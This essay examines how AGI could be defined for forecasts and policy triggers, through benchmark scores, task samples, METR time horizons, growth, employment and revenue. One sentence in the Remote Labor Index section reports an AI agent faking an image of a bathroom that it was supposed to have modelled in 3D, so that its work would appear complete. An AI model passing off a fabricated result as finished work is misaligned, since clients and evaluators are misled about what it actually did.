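When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They came from different harnesses, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. The standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

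| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores are the best result for each harness, and they used different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the one that preserves reasoning. At high effort, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from about $26,000 to $17,000.

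ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Using the same harness also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI had already objected to those conditions. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations had improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

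OpenAI has a reasonable case. The people who played these games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the second harness gives Astra a similar ability. The harness only kept and condensed what Astra had worked out for itself, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is misleading. But outsiders can't see the hidden reasoning, so they can't check what the model carried forward.

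Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they compare this to saying that someone becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Testing the whole system is usually right for a trigger, since the harm or benefit will come from the product people use. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies.

### What a benchmark criterion has to fix

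Based on Astra's launch results, a question about whether AI had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would resolve "yes" with one harness and "no" with the other. The criterion should name the harness and effort setting, or accept the best result from any combination of the two.

It should also state how many attempts a system gets. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Astra scored 99.2% on a test of analysing software "within four attempts". If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 70% of the time on a single attempt would do as well:

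$$1 - (1 - 0.70)^4 \approx 99.2\%.$$

Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that a history test no longer measures a model's memory if the model can search the internet. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

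A definition that compares AI with people also needs to define the human baseline carefully. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took on each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. But that median includes only people who completed the level, so it probably overstates the average person's efficiency.

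A budget limit determines which systems can compete. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. The criterion also needs to specify who runs the test and how to round the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 97.6%, so a threshold of 98% would have led to a dispute over whether the model had met it.

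A workable criterion might be that ARC Prize reports, by the end of 2027, that a publicly available model has scored at least 90% on the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games. The score would have to come from a single run costing no more than $30,000, using the standard harness as it stood on a given date and an effort setting chosen beforehand. The question would resolve "no" if ARC Prize had retired the test without reporting such a result. Strangers could agree on the answer, but it would only establish how well models did on ARC-AGI-3, not whether any of them was AGI.

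### How long a benchmark lasts

According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-3 saturated about six months after its release in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, Astra had scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved.

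A forecast question can still resolve when its benchmark saturates, because resolution depends on whether a model has passed the threshold. Rapid saturation is a problem for policy triggers that need lead time. A regulator who planned to start preparing when a model reached 20% on ARC-AGI-3, and to have safeguards ready by the time one reached 90%, would have had a few months at most.

Saturation also makes it hard to compare models over time. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 77% had a score on MMLU, an older set of exam questions, but only 21% had one on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of fixing bugs in real software. Evaluators rarely ran the old tests on new models, and the new tests didn't exist when the old models came out.

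An index of several benchmarks has the same difficulty. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replaced three of the ten tests in its Intelligence Index because the best models had largely mastered them. On the revised index, the leading model, GPT-5.2, scored 51. A question about when a model will reach 60 has to specify the version of the index.

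Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes train on such material to raise their scores, and advise graders to rephrase questions and check whether the model still succeeds. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. They favour tests with strict access controls, questions that change every month, and questions that software generates during the test. Secrecy has limits, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to its developer's computers. New questions can also be easier or harder than the old ones, so keeping the standard steady would require testing people on each new set.

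Faulty questions can put a threshold out of reach, and may do so for the programming benchmark in Metaculus's general AI question. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores over time, and they level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Faulty questions may be one reason these two curves level off below 100%. The curves are rough guides, since the one for a programming test levels off at 104%, which is impossible. Most of the benchmark pass marks that Hendrycks and colleagues use are between 80% and 95%, which leaves some room for faulty questions.

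### What a high score leaves out

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning when Astra saturated it. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people deal with. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance in learning unfamiliar tasks but does not claim that it is AGI.

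Astra's other results support that caution. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Anyone writing a contract that September could have made Astra pass or fail by their choice of benchmark. AGI Society also reports that nobody had tried Astra on several of the tests researchers have proposed for AGI, and that no test is generally accepted.

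A score should be credited only to the system that earned it. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with both achievements, because a company's systems can do things together that none of them can do alone.

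Even a perfect score on a broad test of ability would not show what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues consider such tendencies, for example willingness to take risks, important for deployment decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a direct predictor of automation. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers still need to establish how well results on each faculty predict performance on real tasks, although weak planning should make long projects difficult and poor social understanding should make a system worse at dealing with people.

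## Samples of real work: definitions by task coverage

Tests on real work give more direct evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs than exams or puzzles do. They also suit definitions like the one in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". But evaluators can't test a system on everything people do for pay, so the result depends on which tasks they choose and how they count them.

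### What "most tasks" has to specify

To apply a definition based on "most tasks", someone has to supply a list of tasks, a weight for each one, a group of people to compare the AI with, a standard of quality and a limit on cost.

A common source for the list is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from it and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results don't show what share of all work AI can do. They found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If they are right, there will be no obvious moment when AI becomes able to do "most" tasks, and the date when a definition is met will depend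 heavily on the share of tasks it requires.

The weights matter just as much. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, and people can do 50 of them remotely. An AI system can do 60 of the 100:

| | Remote tasks | Other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of all wages | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Tasks AI can do | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Share of all wages for those tasks | 35% | 5% | 40% |

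The system can do 60% of tasks but only 40% of paid work. Remote tasks account for 45% of all wages, and the remote tasks the system can do account for 35% of all wages, so it can do 35/45, or 78%, of paid remote work. If "most" means more than half, the system meets definitions based on the number of tasks or on paid remote work, but not one based on all paid work.

An evaluator who tested this system only on remote work would learn little about how much of all paid work it can do. With a score of 78% on paid remote work, it could do 35% of all paid work if it can do none of the non-remote work, or 90% if it can do all of it.

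Counting whole jobs can change the answer again. The 100 tasks might make up ten jobs of ten tasks each. If the 40 tasks that AI can't do all belong to the same four jobs, AI can do the other six completely. If they are spread evenly, every job includes four of them, and AI can't do any job completely.

All of these figures also depend on the comparison group, quality standard and cost limit used to decide whether AI counts as able to do each task.

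### Hand-picked lists

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of people's paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. Because the result is a percentage, people who disagree about where to set the threshold could still use the same measure. But the percentage depends on whether each kind of job counts once or in proportion to the number of people who do it. Nilsson also hoped for a general system that could learn any job, and the fraction alone would not distinguish such a system from thousands of specialized programs.

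A more recent list comes from a bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Seven of the tasks are:

- following the plot of a new film and the characters' motives;
- doing the same for a new novel;
- writing short biographies without inventing facts;
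- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

The other three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Even if AI does all seven tasks in the list, it will be one short, so Brundage needs the judges to find that AI has done work of prize-winning quality in at least one of these three fields. For books and screenplays, that judgment is a matter of taste. Very few people could do any of the three, so Brundage could lose the bet even if AI could do most human work.

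The deadline is still more than a year away. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus cited the list in September 2026 in response to a claim that AGI had arrived. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and its formalization of a proof are relevant to two of the tasks. But Marcus and Brundage did not choose the tasks to represent what people do at work, so even ten successes would not show what share of work AI can do.

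### Sampling paid work

OpenAI released a much larger test, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, those with the highest total wages in each of nine sectors that contribute heavily to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others from the same occupation then compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but gave each one 30 tasks, so 83% is not a share of wages.

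The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human graders compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape and supply a 3D model and realistic images.

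When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher rates by July 2026, the date given by the newsletter Import AI (2026): 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticizes the first one's work. If the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, Fable 5's score would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

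The index weights every project equally. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project, while the totals imply an average of at least 25 hours and $580. A few large projects must account for much of the money, so AI's share of the projects could be very different from its share of the fees.

Epoch AI has taken a third approach, testing models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on a larger set of tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AGI Society reports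 that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another recent test of AI agents.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, and someone could cite either as evidence of how much knowledge work AI can do.

The type of work probably explains much of the gap. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which language models handle well. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate design, video or audio software and notice visual mistakes. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety considered it unprofessional because the prongs were crudely rounded.

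Freelance projects also take longer than typical GDPval tasks, but length seems to matter less. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

Different scoring rules can also produce very different results. Epoch AI's 65% figure allows partial credit, so a model could reach it by meeting about two-thirds of the requirements on every task without finishing any of them. A manager who has to fix the remaining third may save some time but hasn't replaced an employee. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for an unfinished project.

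The choice of grader can also affect whether a threshold is met. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for earlier models matched that of human graders. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. A grader has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI judges are bad at using the software required. The AI judge ranked models almost correctly, so it could still help track progress, but a trigger set at 15% that relied on its scores would have fired too early.

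A cost limit can also change what counts as success. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. On a project that cost a client less than $150, Fable 5 could have matched the freelancer's quality but cost more. The index would count that project as automated, but a definition that requires AI to be cheaper would not.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and another test, APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but warn that even very high scores would not show that AI can automate whole professions. Each test gives the AI a clear assignment with the necessary files. In many jobs, people spend much of their time finding out what a client wants, getting information from colleagues and deciding what to do next, and a sample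 of finished products leaves out most of that work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI starts to fail too often. METR does not report what share of work AI can do. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR estimates the length of some tasks without a reliable human time. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. If a task takes people $t$ hours, the fitted chance is

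$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the fraction equals one-half. Setting it to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

If $h$ is eight hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours and the 99% horizon is eight hours divided by 99, or about five minutes. The same agent can therefore have a horizon of a full working day or a few minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be.

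An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours. It doesn't mean that an agent can work for that long, since AI usually finishes successful tasks several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could rely on such a system for the first group if they could tell in advance which tasks those were.

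METR's human times are for people new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and METR's tasks are mostly tidy, with instructions that contain everything the agent needs and a result that software can check.

### Longer horizons, harder measurements

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Press reports described the result less precisely. For example, Faisal (2026) wrote of "about a work week", normally 40 hours, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate of doubling, horizons would take about two months to grow from 27 to 40 hours.

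METR needed new tasks because models had become too good at the old ones. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, but by early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take people. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

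With so few informative tasks, the statistical method matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the analysis. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, a horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

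If the latest figure of 27 hours could also be off by a factor of 2.3, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That is a large uncertainty about what models can do now, but it affects dates less because, at the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. An error of that size would therefore move the date of any later milestone by about four months.

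Even with new tasks, people have to judge work that software can't check, and they may disagree. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but Newsroom America reports that they still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

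### A horizon as a milestone

A time horizon could settle a forecasting question quite well. One such question might be when METR will first report a 50% horizon of at least 120 hours, or three working weeks, for a public model. The question should name the version of METR's tasks and use the figure as first published, so that a later correction doesn't change the answer. It also needs a deadline and a default answer, because METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026, for example, METR had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

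Such a criterion would make RAND's proposed trigger, the autonomous completion of "multiweek" software projects, much easier to apply. If the recent trend continues, 50% horizons will reach 80 hours (two work weeks) around May 2027 and 120 hours (three work weeks) around July. Requiring 80% success would add about seven months if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, as in the example above. The required reliability therefore affects the date more than the choice between two and three weeks does.

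The milestone would be much less informative about work in general. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index and found that the method fitted poorly. Longer projects weren't harder for AI, so there was no project length at which success fell to 50%.

METR's time horizons may not describe even software and research work inside AI companies very well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capabilities instead of using METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have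 been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look less capable than they are. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap, and we would expect a gap in this direction if real work is messier than METR's tasks.

Forecasters who use horizons as a sign of some larger change also have to decide how long a horizon that change requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had assumed this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but he reduced this to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. With horizons doubling every four months, as he then expected, that change alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

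Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) expected by November that AI would reach a similar milestone for researchers in 2027. They changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That estimate is closer to what they wanted to predict than a time horizon is.

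## Economic data and employers' choices: definitions by substitution

A model's test scores can rise for years before any employer changes its working practices. Economic-substitution definitions instead use economic evidence, such as growth, jobs, revenue, or employers' choices between people and AI.

### How the industrial revolution became 30% a year

Karnofsky's 2016 definitions of transformative AI contain no growth rate. His later wording, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, is "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which has no number either.

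The number came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who wrote a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that economic growth was about 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and about 1% after it. It is now 2% to 3%, so another tenfold acceleration would bring it to between 20% and 30%.

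Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used the top of that range to define a separate term, "explosive growth", as growth of 30% a year in gross world product (the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year). His full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and keeps Cotra's range for transformative AI. Growth of 25% would therefore count as transformative but not explosive.

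An economy growing at rate $g$ doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. That is about 23 years at 3%, 3.8 years at 20% and 2.6 years at 30%. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

A tenfold acceleration in growth is one way to define "as large as the industrial revolution", but there are others. In percentage points, growth rose by 0.9 in the industrial revolution, while going from 3% to 30% would be a rise of 27. A smaller acceleration could also transform the world if it lasted. At 6% growth a year, the economy would be 18 times as large after 50 years, compared with about four times at 3%.

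Cotra's own wording also varies in a way that affects resolution. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that "makes growth go 10x faster". She described it to the Future of Life Institute as systems "capable of causing" that acceleration, and her report assumes that everyone who could profit from the AI uses it. Growth statistics can settle only the first version, because regulation or slow adoption could hold growth at 3% while an AI capable of causing much faster growth already existed.

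Even thresholds as similar as "tenfold" and "20% to 30%" can lead to different results. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarizes a model by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18%, and wages fall by about 85%. This meets a tenfold threshold but not a 20% one, so a government that had tied income support to 20% growth would not yet provide it, despite the fall in wages.

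### What growth figures miss

Whether a forecaster expects economic growth to pass 30% a year depends on their economic theory as well as their expectations about AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, with people who find growth above 30% a year plausible. Someone could expect very capable AI soon and still side with Acemoglu if they thought that a few tasks only people can do would hold back the rest of the economy.

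In 2021, Davidson explicitly distinguished the arrival of human-level AI from explosive economic growth. He estimated a chance above 30% that human-level AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and a chance above one in three that such growth then follows, for an overall chance of 10% or more. At the low end of those estimates, two out of three worlds with human-level AI would never meet the growth condition. In RAND simulations, a scenario meant to represent the emergence of AGI raised economic growth by only 3.8 percentage points.

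The worry about missed triggers has some historical support. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed material life, yet US growth stayed at around 2% a year throughout. A growth test would have missed all three changes. Open Philanthropy meant something larger by "transformative", but people who use the term more loosely would count them.

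The statistics also arrive late. If growth jumps to 30% on 1 January and the official figure for that year comes out six months after the year ends, the economy will by then be 48% larger ($1.3^{1.5}$ times its original size). Government shutdowns can lengthen the delay. Bloomberg's *One in Four Unemployed Americans Has a College Degree, Most Ever* (2025) drew on US employment figures for September that came out in late November, after a shutdown. Statisticians then revise their first estimates, so a question has to specify which edition of the figures counts.

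Things that AI makes almost free are harder to count. Gross world product weights each product by its value. If legal, medical and other expert advice made up 10% of the economy, AI cut its price by 99%, people used ten times as much of it, and nothing else changed, measured growth would depend on which prices were used. At the old prices, the economy would grow from 100 to 190, or by 90%. At the new prices, it would grow from 90.1 to 91, or by 1%. Statisticians commonly compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives 39%. The same events could therefore fall far short of a 30% threshold or pass it easily.

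Growth can also pass 30% for reasons unrelated to AI. If war or a pandemic shrank the economy by a quarter, recovering to its previous size would count as 33% growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey question avoided this by comparing world GDP with its previous annual peak. This adjustment doesn't help if AI itself causes a disaster, because output would fall and the condition would never be met.

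For safety policy, the biggest drawback of a growth threshold is that growth comes last, possibly long after a dangerous system exists. Muehlhauser notes that the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most came later. He thought AI might similarly "lock in" a transformation before it showed up in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the point when AI has some physical impact from the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A growth threshold could easily be crossed after the second point.

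### The missing office jobs

Employment figures come out monthly and are closer to what many people fear. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if earlier growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

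The 1.5 million figure depends on a trend line. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, and extending its 2005–2019 trend gives 33.4 million. Someone who expected growth to be about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower after 2019 would find no gap. A contract based on "jobs below trend" would need to fix the trend in advance, and the parties might not agree on one.

The timing does not point clearly to AI either. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, too late to have started the decline. Output in those sectors kept growing, which is consistent with automation but also with companies cutting staff they had never needed. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists automation together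 with streamlining and the correction of pandemic over-hiring. The November report also mentions higher interest rates, and Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Jobs & Hiring Trends Report* (2026) describes unsettled tariff policy and falling immigration in the same period.

Comparing industries gives better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. Interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce that difference. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which was especially strong in technology, so part of the drop could be a return to normal.

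Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. They checked whether wages and employment changed more after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily than in the others. This comparison removes any influence that affects both groups equally. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the heavily exposed occupations, but they detected no effect on employment. The wage effect was largest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest, which is not what one would expect if AI were mainly replacing well-paid office workers.

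The two studies are compatible, because Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025 and a drop in hiring across whole departments might not show up in a comparison of occupations. If both are right, AI could be affecting pay in some jobs and hiring in others, and a trigger that measured only employment would miss the effect on pay.

Anyone drafting an employment criterion has to decide whether to mention AI. "White-collar employment falls below 31 million" is easy to check, but an ordinary recession would satisfy it. "AI eliminates a million jobs" is closer to what the drafter means, but someone has to establish that AI was the cause. Citing a published report would not remove this difficulty, because resolvers could rely on different parts of it. For example, the Burning Glass Institute subtitled its November report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but cautions in the report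 that AI may not fully explain the gap.

Some policies can use the simple criterion because the cause of the job losses doesn't matter. A government could extend unemployment benefits or pay for retraining whenever office employment falls sharply, since people without work need help whatever the reason. But the justification for a tax on AI companies to compensate displaced workers depends on AI having displaced them, so someone has to judge whether it did, probably after a long argument.

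### Revenue

AI companies know their revenue long before economists can measure AI's economic effects. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolated this revenue in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). It started from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave the method some weight but noted that nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI. The reported $100 billion profit test, which Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* mentions, uses a single figure without establishing that it would amount to AGI.

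Narrower comparisons have a clearer meaning, but those based on revenue depend on price as well as on the amount of work done. In a discussion of their forecasts, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggested watching whether revenue from AI coding tools was about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. If AI did all the engineers' work at 5% of the cost, its revenue would be only 5% of their former income. Competition could therefore keep revenue below the threshold even if nobody wrote code by hand anymore.

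Revenue can also move differently from capability. According to a commentary in Second Thoughts, an early scoring of *AI 2027* put AI companies' revenue at 80% of the predicted level, but AI's effect on the speed of research at only 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by more than the scenario had predicted for that date. We can't tell from this one case whether revenue was the better early signal or the early estimates of research speed were too low.

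AI companies could easily manipulate a revenue trigger. Two companies could buy each other's services and both report higher sales. A company could multiply its best month by twelve to pass a threshold, or give products away to stay below one. It could also keep its strongest model for internal use, where the model earns nothing directly. Audited accounts and a fixed accounting period would prevent the cruder tricks, but they wouldn't stop a company from keeping a model private.

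### What an AI company would rather lose

The AI Futures Project defines its main milestones by a choice an AI company would make, so they can occur long before economic growth or employment changes. The first, Automated Coder, arrives when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This kind of definition doesn't require a list of tasks or weights for them, because the company would consider all of its work when choosing.

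However, this milestone requires less than full automation. Suppose a company's engineers can produce 100 units of work a month without AI, AI can produce 110 without engineers, and together they produce 300. If it had to choose, the company would keep the AI, so the milestone would be met. But dismissing the engineers would still reduce its output by almost two-thirds. The group's 2025 description, an AI that can replace a project's "entire coding staff", sounds much more demanding.

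The comparison can also shift because people get worse at working without AI. If AI writes a codebase too large for anyone to maintain by hand, engineers without AI might manage only 50 units, and an AI that produces 60 would qualify. The next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, partly avoids this problem. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, though those people would still have to work without tools they are used to.

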